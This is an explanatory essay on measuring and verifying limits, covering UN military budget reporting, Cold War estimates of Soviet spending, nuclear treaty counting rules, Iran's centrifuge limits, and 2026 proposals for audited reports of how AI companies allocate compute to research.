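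This detail is hard to provide, though, because few countries keep their accounts by both purpose and force. The 1977 experts said the others could merge some cells, estimate them from plans, or change their accounting, and hoped they would eventually change it. The experts also expected the full form to reveal figures that some governments kept secret, and suggested merging cells until negotiators could settle the matter.

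Nineteen states commented on the design. The Netherlands pointed out that countries differ in how much military strength they get for their money, so equal cuts in spending could produce unequal and destabilising cuts in forces. It wanted states to report the number and quality of their weapons as well. Venezuela objected that the system relied on good faith. The Soviet Union dismissed the technical studies as a distraction from cutting budgets.

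### The 1980 trial

The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1980) describes a trial in which fourteen states filled in the form. They reported $176 billion, or 35–40% of the world's military spending, and the United States accounted for 60% of the reported amount. No member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, took part.

The panel of budget specialists that ran the trial concluded that the form was workable. Even so, the totals did not cover the same things:

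- France, Italy and Mexico reported planned budgets instead of actual spending.
- The American figures were for the year to September 1978, and the French ones for 1980.
- Belgium counted its gendarmerie, a police force with military duties, as paramilitary. The Netherlands put a similar force under combat forces, and West Germany did not count its border police at all.
- The United States included retirement pay, while Indonesia left out pension funds.
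- Sweden argued that civil defence protects civilians and adds nothing to military strength. The panel agreed to move it outside the total.

Conscription was harder to deal with, because a government can pay conscripts far less than their labour is worth. The UN therefore asked governments to report on the form what conscripts would have earned in civilian jobs. Austria reported about 3.8 billion schillings for 33,450 person-years of service. At the exchange rate of the time, that was nearly $290 million, equal to about a third of the $882 million it reported as its total military spending. A country with volunteers would have paid most of that amount in wages and reported it as military spending.

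The panel also had to convert fourteen currencies into one. Exchange rates mainly reflect the prices of goods that countries trade, but armies buy much that isn't traded between countries, above all the labour of their own citizens. For five countries, the panel tried purchasing power parities instead, which are exchange rates set so that a sum of money buys the same goods in each country.

| Country | Spending at exchange rates | Spending at purchasing power parity | Change |
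|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | $19.4 billion | $14.2 billion | −27% |
| France | $21.7 billion | $17.5 billion | −19% |
| Italy | $7.0 billion | $7.3 billion | +5% |
| Netherlands | $4.5 billion | $3.2 billion | −28% |
| Belgium | $2.7 billion | $2.0 billion | −24% |

West Germany spent 2.8 times as much as Italy by the first method and 1.9 times as much by the second, although both were industrialised Western European economies. The two methods can differ much more for poorer countries. The panel cited research in which India's output per person in 1970 was more than three times as high at purchasing power parity as at exchange rates.

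The parities in the table reflect prices across the whole economy. The project that produced them collected prices in 153 categories of goods and services, none of them specifically military. A country with cheap bread and haircuts doesn't necessarily produce fighter aircraft cheaply.

### Military price indexes

Comparing one country's spending over time raises a similar problem. SIPRI corrected for inflation with consumer prices, and the US arms control agency used a price index for the whole economy. Few countries had an index of military prices.

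The choice of price index would matter in a treaty. Suppose a country with a military budget of 100 promises to cut its real spending by 10%, and over the year consumer prices rise by 5% while military prices rise by 10%. If the treaty adjusts for consumer prices, the new budget is 94.5, which buys 14% less for the armed forces than before. If it adjusts for military prices, the new budget is 99, which buys 10% less.

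In 1982 another expert group examined price comparisons in detail for the first time, according to UNODA's *Reduction of Military Budgets*. The group recommended military price indexes and parities for each state. Between 1983 and 1985 a further group built them for the states that agreed to take part, and the study was published as UNODA's *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1986).

The negotiations that were supposed to use this work produced no agreement to cut budgets. Western governments insisted on comparable figures before they would discuss cuts, and the Warsaw Pact rejected that condition. The UN's Disarmament Commission agreed on most of the principles for reducing budgets in 1986, but the dispute over disclosure delayed their adoption until 1989.

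UNODA's *Military Expenditure* describes how the form stayed in use while its purpose changed from reducing budgets to building trust between states. The detailed grid stayed almost the same, although it covers far more than most governments need to report to reassure a neighbour.

### Who fills in the form

States have been able to report every year since 1981. The United Nations history gives averages up to 2009. The later figures are the number of returns in each year's official report, and a few more usually arrive afterwards.

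| Period | Returns a year |
|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 23 |
| 1991–2000 | 32 |
| 2001–2009 | 74 |
| 2019 | 28 |
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 57 |
| 2025 | 62 |

The 2019 figure comes from the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2019). The rise after 2000 followed regional workshops and a simplified form with only a few rows and columns. Of the 62 states that reported in 2025, 23 used the detailed form and 23 the simplified one. Seven gave a single figure, eight had nothing to report and one used its own format. France was the only permanent member of the Security Council to report, so the 2025 reports don't cover the spending of the United States, China, Russia or Britain.

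Secrecy explains only some of the missing returns. The UN and SIPRI looked at 90 states that had reported for at most one year between 2002 and 2008. Sixteen of them published enough online to complete at least most of the simplified form, and another 46 published a total or a basic breakdown. Twenty-one published nothing that the researchers could find. SIPRI's guide for officials, *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures*, explains how to fill in the form from public budgets.

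Even completed returns may not be comparable. SIPRI checked returns against other sources and found that military pensions were the item states most often left out. In the 2025 returns, pensions made up 39% of Argentina's total and 16% of Australia's. Leaving them out would reduce Argentina's reported spending by about two fifths without any change in its forces.

States also have reasons to stretch the definition. In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise their spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go to loosely defined "defence- and security-related" items. SIPRI's researchers warned that this invites creative accounting and cited Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to Sicily toward the target, according to Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026). A spending target tempts governments to relabel civilian costs as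 military. The League's negotiators had worried that a spending limit would lead governments to hide military costs.

### Two prices for the same forces

Even if two countries report everything honestly and use the same definitions, a comparison of their forces can depend on whose prices it uses. This is the index number problem, and an invented example shows how large the effect can be.

Country A has 10 soldiers and 10 aircraft. Country B has 30 soldiers and 5 aircraft of the same kind. A soldier costs 10 in A but only 1 in B, where wages are low. An aircraft costs 10 in both countries.

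| | A's force | B's force | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A's prices | 100 + 100 = 200 | 300 + 50 = 350 | 1.75 |
| At B's prices | 10 + 100 = 110 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 0.73 |

B's force is 75% larger than A's at A's prices and 27% smaller at B's prices, and both calculations are correct. Each country has bought more of what is cheap at home, so its force looks bigger at the other's prices. Finding the correct exchange rate would not resolve the difference, because each row uses only one country's currency.

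Economists often take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which here is 1.13. It is a reasonable compromise if one number is needed, but it doesn't show which force would win a war or how much each burdens its country's economy.

### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

The Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 17 billion roubles a year in the 1970s, which Western analysts considered far too low. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its own estimate. It used satellite photographs and other intelligence to count Soviet soldiers, ships, missiles and aircraft, then worked out what the United States would have to pay to build, man and operate the same forces.

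In January 1980, the CIA published an estimate that Soviet defence activities in 1979 would have cost about $165 billion at American prices, while American defence activities cost $108 billion. The Soviet effort was therefore about 50% larger in dollars, but only about 30% larger when the agency valued both sides in roubles.

The rouble estimates were meant to show how much of the Soviet economy went to defence. In May 1976 the CIA roughly doubled them, to 50–55 billion roubles for 1975, and raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output from 6–8% to 11–13%. Most of the change came from new information about Soviet prices rather than the discovery of more forces, and the CIA's dollar estimates hardly moved.

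The revision meant that Soviet factories were much less efficient at making weapons than the CIA had thought. The same tanks and missiles cost the country twice as much as the agency had estimated. Someone who read the rouble figure as a measure of military strength would have wrongly concluded that the forces were larger, when only their burden on the economy was greater.

### Holzman's critique

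Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, argued in the journal *International Security* in 1980 that the dollar comparison exaggerated Soviet spending. The Soviet Union had several million soldiers, mostly conscripts on very low pay, and the CIA valued them at the wages of American volunteers.

This made the Soviet total depend on American pay policy. In the invented case, if A raises its soldiers' pay from 10 to 15, its own force is worth 250 at the new prices and B's is worth 500. The value of B's force has risen from 1.75 times A's to twice A's, although B has recruited no one. The United States raised military pay when it ended conscription in the early 1970s, and critics in Congress pointed out that this increased the dollar cost of the Soviet army. Under California's SB 1047, a rise in cloud rents would similarly have increased the official value of computing that AI developers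 did on chips they already owned.

Holzman also doubted the rouble comparison. To value American forces in roubles, the CIA needed rouble prices for advanced American weapons that Soviet industry did not make and perhaps could not have made. He thought the agency's prices for them were too low. If B could build A's advanced aircraft only at a cost of 30 each, while B's own simpler aircraft still cost 10, A's force would be worth 310 at B's prices and B's force would be worth 80, about a quarter as much. Holzman argued that with realistic prices for American technology, the Soviet lead in roubles could shrink greatly or even disappear.

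The CIA replied that it had never hidden the index number problem. It published the rouble comparison alongside the dollar one and warned that dollar costs measured neither military effectiveness nor the burden on the Soviet economy. It also argued that Soviet spending was higher than US spending in both currencies, so the choice of prices changed only the size of the gap.

That last argument is convincing only if the rouble prices are sound. In the invented case, which force is larger depends on which set of prices is used, so a comparison that gives the same answer with both sets is stronger evidence. But Holzman objected that the rouble prices were partly guesswork. The agency had good dollar prices for ordinary equipment but very little evidence of what an American computer or jet engine would cost in roubles. Its own 1976 revision had shown that its rouble prices could be wrong by a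 factor of two.

The physical counts also contained errors. In 1983, after years of reporting steady growth in Soviet weapons purchases, the CIA told Congress that they had hardly grown since 1976. Still, other analysts could correct a count of missiles with a better photograph or apply different prices to the same count, which they could not have done with an estimate that began with a total in roubles.

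In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the previous official figure but still well below the CIA's estimates. By November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1991) included its return.

### Estimates of China's spending

A similar dispute now concerns China, which did not submit the UN reporting form in 2025. China's published defence budget leaves out some items that other countries count as military, and estimates of the true total differ by a factor of more than two.

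SIPRI adds items such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police and some military research, and converts the total at the market exchange rate. The US Department of Defense also adds spending it believes the budget omits, and gave a wide range in its 2024 report on China's military. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham added missing items and adjusted for China's lower prices in a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, did both in another 2024 study and got a much higher figure.

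| Estimate | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| China's official budget, at the exchange rate | 2024 | $232 billion |
| SIPRI | 2024 | $314 billion |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | $330–450 billion |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | 2024 | About $470 billion |
| Eaglen | 2022 | $711 billion |

Eaglen's figure is close to the American defence budget for the same year. Fravel and his colleagues estimate Chinese spending at a little over a third of comparable American spending. They argue that estimates near $700 billion rest on mistakes about what to include and how to adjust for prices. They also include more in the American total, such as nuclear weapons work outside the Pentagon's budget, which lowers China's share further.

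Adjusting for prices can change the estimate more than adding the missing items. SIPRI's additions raise China's official figure by about a third. A purchasing power parity for China's whole economy values a yuan at roughly twice its market rate, so applying it would raise SIPRI's total to around $630 billion. That would be too high if advanced weapons are not as cheap in China as food and housing. The 1980 panel wanted parities for military goods for the same reason.

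The economist Peter Robertson has since built such parities, using separate relative prices for personnel, operations and equipment, so that a Chinese soldier's low wage is treated differently from the price of a destroyer. He still has to assume how China divides its budget among the three categories. China would provide that breakdown if it filled in the detailed UN form.

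## Missile and centrifuge limits: counting machines that inspectors can see

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, a year before the UN General Assembly called for cuts in military budgets. The budget talks stalled over how much each government would disclose. The missile agreement avoided that problem by limiting machines that each side could already count by satellite.

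### Launchers in the 1972 agreement

Missile launchers include the underground silos that usually hold land-based intercontinental missiles and the vertical tubes that hold missiles on submarines. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), a copy of the text from the Federation of American Scientists, bars the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but they had to retire older launchers one for one to go above 656 and 740 respectively.

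Each country checked the other by "national technical means", mostly satellite photographs, so no inspector had to enter either country. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers.

A satellite can photograph a silo but not the warheads inside it. By 1972 the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. In the first half of the 1970s it deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, in silos that had held single-warhead missiles. That added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union later did the same with larger missiles, some carrying ten warheads.

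The agreement explicitly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. It tried to limit missile size by banning the conversion of silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, and by limiting any increase in a silo's dimensions to 10–15%. But a silo whose depth and diameter both grew by 15% would hold about 50% more. The two sides also failed to agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the United States announced its own. The text did not limit bombers or missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder to count from above.

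*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, defended the freeze anyway. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. According to the notes, the choice was between capping the Soviet lead in launchers and letting it grow until it threatened the American lead in weapons.

### Counting warheads by missile type

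The next treaty, SALT II of 1979, aimed to limit arms "quantitatively and qualitatively" (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty treated every missile of that type as having them. The United States never ratified it.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. According to the treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, a deployed missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number listed for its type, even if it carried fewer. For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles (the heat-resistant shells around warheads) that any missile of that type had carried in a flight test. If a test missile carried out the procedure for releasing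 a warhead without releasing one, that counted too.

A country could still have tested a large missile with one warhead and added more later. For most new types, the treaty therefore set a minimum:

minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested

Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can deliver, including its warheads and the mechanism that releases them. Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its maker tests it with a single 150-kilogram reentry vehicle. The formula gives 5.3, which the treaty rounds down, so every missile of that type counts as carrying five warheads.

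This method needed much more access than a count of silos. Each side had to broadcast the measurements from its missile tests unencrypted and hand over recordings, with exceptions for up to eleven tests a year. Inspectors could visit missile bases and check that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number listed for it. Road-mobile launchers had to stay in small restricted areas, with at most ten in each, unless they were on exercises or being moved. Their missiles had individual identification marks.

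The count for bombers was partly a political bargain. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight, though it could carry up to 16. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, no matter how many weapons it carried. The usual justification was that bombers take hours to arrive, so they are less suited to a surprise attack.

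### Counting the warheads on each missile

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped the listed numbers. It counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile and one warhead for every heavy bomber, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

| Agreement | What it counted | Main limits for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers | Existing land-based launchers, plus 710 (US) or 950 (Soviet) on submarines |
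| START I, 1991 | Missiles and bombers | 1,600 |
| | Warheads, by type of missile or bomber | 6,000 |
| | Total throw-weight | 3,600 tonnes |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 |
| | Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 |
| | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one per bomber | 1,550 |

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives the limits in the last three rows.

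A hypothetical example shows how much the counting rules matter. A country has 200 submarine missiles that can each carry eight warheads but currently carry four. It also has 50 bombers that can each carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

| Counting rule | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 agreement | 200 launchers | Not covered | 200 launchers |
| START I (American bomber rule) | 1,600 | 500 | 2,100 warheads |
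| New START | 800 | 50 | 850 warheads |
| Most that the force could carry | 1,600 | 1,000 | 2,600 warheads |

START I's rule counts the warheads that the missiles could carry, which is more than they do carry. New START's rule counts the warheads actually on the missiles, so it leaves out the 800 empty places that the country could fill from storage. It also leaves out 950 of the weapons that the bombers could carry. FAS (2010) pointed out that New START lowered the legal limit without requiring either side to destroy any warheads, and that it allowed almost as many deployed warheads as a 2002 treaty had.

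Because two missiles of the same type could now carry different numbers of warheads, inspectors had to look at individual missiles. At a base, they chose one and counted its reentry vehicles, which the host could cover to hide their design. The two countries also sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026).

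### What remains after New START

The inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023). The treaty therefore capped deployed warheads for almost six years when the two sides could not inspect each other's missiles.

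New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

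Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, though the treaty's ban on concealment has lapsed too. Warhead numbers are now estimates. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* gives SIPRI's figures for January 2026: 1,796 deployed Russian warheads, up from 1,588 in 2022, and about 1,770 American ones. Both are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but that does not prove a breach, because SIPRI includes the weapons kept at bomber bases, while the treaty counted one per bomber.

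The empty warhead slots on missiles now matter more because either country can legally fill them. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the Trump administration would be right to do so.

### Separative work

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers also limited machines, namely the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that most reactors and uranium bombs rely on. A centrifuge spins uranium as a gas, so the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward and the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many of them in groups called cascades.

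Kilograms of product are a poor measure of a plant's capacity, because a kilogram takes more work the more enriched it is. The standard physical measure is the separative work unit, or SWU. For a given job it equals:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V is higher for uranium that is further from an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238, so the formula measures how far the plant has separated them.

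Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the highest level the deal allowed, and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. It needs 8.2 kilograms of natural uranium and produces 7.2 kilograms of waste. The terms for the product and the waste are 3.0 and 41.6, and the term for the natural uranium is 39.9, so the plant does 3.0 + 41.6 − 39.9, or about 4.7 SWU, of work.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) gives the yearly output of several Iranian centrifuge models. The table applies those figures to 5,060 machines, the number the deal allowed Iran to use for enrichment at its Natanz plant.

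| Model | SWU per machine per year | Capacity of 5,060 machines | Machines needed to match 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9–1.0 | About 5,060 SWU | 5,060 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 18,700 SWU | 1,370 |
| IR-6 | 6.5 (estimate) | 32,900 SWU | 780 |
| IR-8 | 13 (estimate) | 65,800 SWU | 390 |

The last two columns are scaled so that the IR-1 equals 1.0. Iran could make about 1.1 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.67% a year with 5,060 of these old machines, and about 7 tonnes with the same number of IR-6s. The IR-8 figure is the least certain, because that model had not yet enriched any uranium when the Institute published its report.

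### How the deal treated advanced models

The negotiators allowed only one centrifuge model to produce enriched uranium, which made a simple count meaningful. *The Final Deal*, the main text as published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), states the limit as a total capacity in IR-1 machines. *Annex I*, the technical annex from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets the number at 5,060 for ten years, in no more than 30 cascades.

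Iran could test advanced centrifuges only in small numbers, such as one IR-5 and a cascade of up to ten IR-4s. After eight and a half years it could test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s. It had to mix the enriched uranium from these tests back with the waste, so that research did not add to its stock. Iran could design new centrifuges on computers, but it needed approval from a commission of the deal's members before testing a prototype.

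Before the deal, Natanz had more than 16,000 centrifuges. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran put about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms into monitored storage. There were only a tenth as many IR-2ms, but by the Institute's figures they had more than a third of the IR-1s' combined capacity. The Institute estimated that reinstalling them would cut the time Iran needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from twelve months to seven.

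The ban on producing enriched uranium with advanced centrifuges was temporary, so the negotiators also needed a conversion ratio. They put it in a confidential plan, which the Associated Press obtained in 2016 and the Institute described in detail. In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with IR-2ms or IR-4s. If the new machines each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500 of them. If they each produced 5 or more, it could install 2,500. Between those values, the number allowed would fall as output per machine rose, keeping the total at about 12,500 SWU a year.

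Iran would therefore have had fewer machines but about two and a half times the capacity. The Institute estimated that adding one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s would bring the total to nearly 14,600 SWU, enough to cut the time needed to enrich uranium for one bomb to four months.

The rule also left a gap for higher-performing machines. If Iran had improved its centrifuges to 6 SWU each, it could still have installed 2,500 and reached 15,000 SWU. The Institute warned that this gave Iran a reason to make its centrifuges spin faster. Another clause might have closed the gap by adjusting the numbers every eight months as measured performance changed, but the Institute considered the text ambiguous.

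### What inspectors needed to see

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could count the installed machines by walking through the hall at Natanz. The deal gave them daily access on request. Electronic seals and continuous monitoring covered the machines in storage, and an inspector had to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran could replace it.

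Checking capacity took more than counting. The IAEA needed an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three models, and instruments to measure enrichment levels as the plant ran. (Someone checking a data centre would similarly need to know the model and performance of the AI chips as well as their number.)

Counting centrifuges at Natanz also could not rule out a secret plant elsewhere. Iran therefore had to give inspectors an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, the main spinning parts of a centrifuge, and for 20 years let them monitor the equipment that makes these parts. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, the procedure for resolving a dispute over access could take up to 24 days.

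The deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms in gas form, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 4.7 SWU per kilogram, the permitted IR-1s could have produced that much in about ten weeks. Iran had to sell or dilute anything above the limit, so the limit would have made an error in estimating a centrifuge's output matter less.

### After the United States left

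The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and installed many more advanced centrifuges. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring, and the IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuges and rotor tubes Iran was making.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and attacks since February 2026 have hit them again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant this September but have not had access to the other main sites since the first strikes, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, and its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

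The largest known gap is about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA estimates that this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections at the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met.

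Satellites help only a little in counting centrifuges. They have recorded vehicles near tunnels at Isfahan (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Diplomats suspect that the tunnels contain an enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 and that inspectors have never visited. Satellite images cannot show whether the plant holds any centrifuges, or which model.

### Why the treaties did not limit spending

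None of these agreements set a budget limit. The CIA's uncertain estimates of Soviet spending suggest that such a limit would have been much harder to check than a limit on silos, which both governments could count.

A spending limit would also have left existing machines in place. Iran had already paid for its centrifuges by 2015, so it could have cut its nuclear budget sharply and kept enriching with all of them. The other governments cared about what the machines could do, regardless of what they had cost.

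### Whether crude counts are worth having

One view is that a crude limit is useful if both sides can check it. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR that New START's limits, notifications and inspections are credited with creating a lot of stability. The 1972 freeze was a poor measure of destructive power, but it stopped the Soviet Union from digging more silos, and the United States could see that it had.

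The opposing view is that limiting the number of machines pushes countries to make each one more capable. A country that cannot add launchers can put more warheads on each one, and a country with a fixed number of centrifuges gains by making each one faster. In the 1970s both superpowers added thousands of warheads under the launcher freeze.

The history only partly supports the claim that the limits caused these improvements. The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the freeze, and Iran was installing IR-2m centrifuges before the 2015 deal. Both countries would probably have improved their machines anyway, but the limits made improvements more valuable by ruling out adding more machines.

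A better unit can weaken that incentive. Under START I, a missile with ten warheads counted ten times as much toward the 6,000-warhead limit as a missile with one, so adding warheads to a missile meant giving them up elsewhere. Iran's conversion rule would have worked similarly between 3.6 and 5 SWU. But these units depend on access that a government can withdraw, as Russia and Iran both did, whereas silos can be counted by satellite.

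## Proposals for audited reports of how AI companies use compute

AI companies could voluntarily give outside auditors the kind of access that arms inspectors depend on. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published two proposals for such access. Developers would regularly report how they divide their computing among research, serving customers and other uses, and auditors would verify the reports.

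The group wants these reports because it supports "pacing", its term for slowing AI development. For example, a company could promise to use at most 10% of its compute for AI research and development (R&D). At present, nobody outside the company could check whether it kept that promise, even from accounts as detailed as Anthropic's.

Lifland's proposal of 10 November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every way of slowing AI needs audited reports of compute use, including ways that don't limit compute directly. For example, if a law required approval for large training runs, auditors would still have to know how a company was using its other chips, because it could carry out an unapproved run on them.

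Lifland also argues that delaying training runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and the company could apply all the improvements at once when it was allowed to train. Experiments on algorithms also need compute, so a cap on all research compute slows both training and work on algorithms.

Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using any others. Suppose a company reports 100,000 chips, with 15% of them on research, but has another 20,000 unreported chips that do only research. The true share of chips on research is 29%, even though the report is correct for every chip the auditors saw.

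### From workload logs to a published report

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could produce the report. The company would keep a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Depending on the job, it would also give the model, the code or data, and whether the output goes into training. Some entries would refer to others, so that auditors could trace an experiment back to the internal AI agent that started it. In the paper's sample log, one research job takes 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, while other jobs run on H100s, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

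Existing logs don't always record which type of chip a job used. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about one of the university's clusters, reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date and values them at $2.7 million at public rental rates. According to the page, this value is only an estimate because the accounting software records that a job used a GPU but not which model. Without the model, nobody could convert the hours into H100-equivalents either.

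Once the chip types are recorded, the company can convert its chip-hours into a single unit such as H100-equivalents. Larsen and Dean (2026) call the result "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" in the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

The company next sorts its jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't, using AI classifiers and staff. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes training better models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating data, and running AI agents to help with any of these.

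Even honest mistakes in sorting would skew the reported split. If the classifiers put 5% of the hours in each category into the other one, a company that uses 15% of its compute for capabilities would report 18.5%, because the other category is much larger and would have more hours misclassified.

The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips, chips down for repair and new racks it hasn't started using. The first column below is Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure. The second is their example of a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

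| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output goes back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20% of all compute, including idle chips. As a share of the chips in use, the figures would be 71% and 22%. A company that had just received a large shipment of chips and not yet switched them on would report a lower research share if it counted idle chips, even though its research had not changed.

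Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the allocation every two weeks, along with the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If the 30 draws were independent, a project using a tenth of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and one using a hundredth would have a 26% chance.

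The disclosures would first appear in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if a false one could have serious consequences.

A third-party auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to find its gaps. They estimate that additional auditing measures, if companies accept them, could keep the error to about 6% even for a slowdown. In the blog version, they add that they aren't very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

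If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a reported capabilities share of 15% could really be 21%. If it is 6% of the reported share, the true share would be at most about 16%. A regulator would need to know which meaning applies before it could set a cap.

### How the choice of unit changes a percentage

Although a percentage has no unit, it avoids the problem of comparing unlike chips only if every use has the same mix of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s doing research and 100,000 newer chips serving customers, all running around the clock. Suppose each newer chip counts as 2.3 H100s, Epoch AI's ratio for Google's TPUv7, and rents for twice as much as an H100.

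| Unit | Research share, H100s on research | Research share, newer chips on research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 50% | 50% |
| H100-equivalents | 30% | 70% |
| Cost at market rents | 33% | 67% |

The last column shows the result if the company swaps the two fleets. Its chip-hours stay the same, but the research share more than doubles when measured in H100-equivalents.

Under a 40% cap on research, the first arrangement would exceed the cap in chip-hours but comply in the other two units. The gap between 30% and 50% is more than three times the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. Unless the company's promise named the unit, auditors could verify every entry in the log and still not know whether the company had kept it.

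A cap in plain chip-hours would also encourage companies to do their research on their best chips. Under a 15% cap, the company could use 30,000 of its 200,000 chips for research. Those chips would have 9% of its total peak arithmetic if they were H100s and 21% if they were the newer chips. A 15% cap in H100-equivalents would let it use 49,500 H100s or about 21,500 newer chips, which have the same peak arithmetic.

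Weighting by rent gives companies much less reason to favour one chip, but relative rents change. If the newer chips in the example were B200s, then at Silicon Data's rents, research on the H100s would have been 29% of the total in January 2026 and 34% in August, without any change in the work. A company with a cap of 30% would have exceeded it because the rent for H100s rose faster than the rent for B200s.

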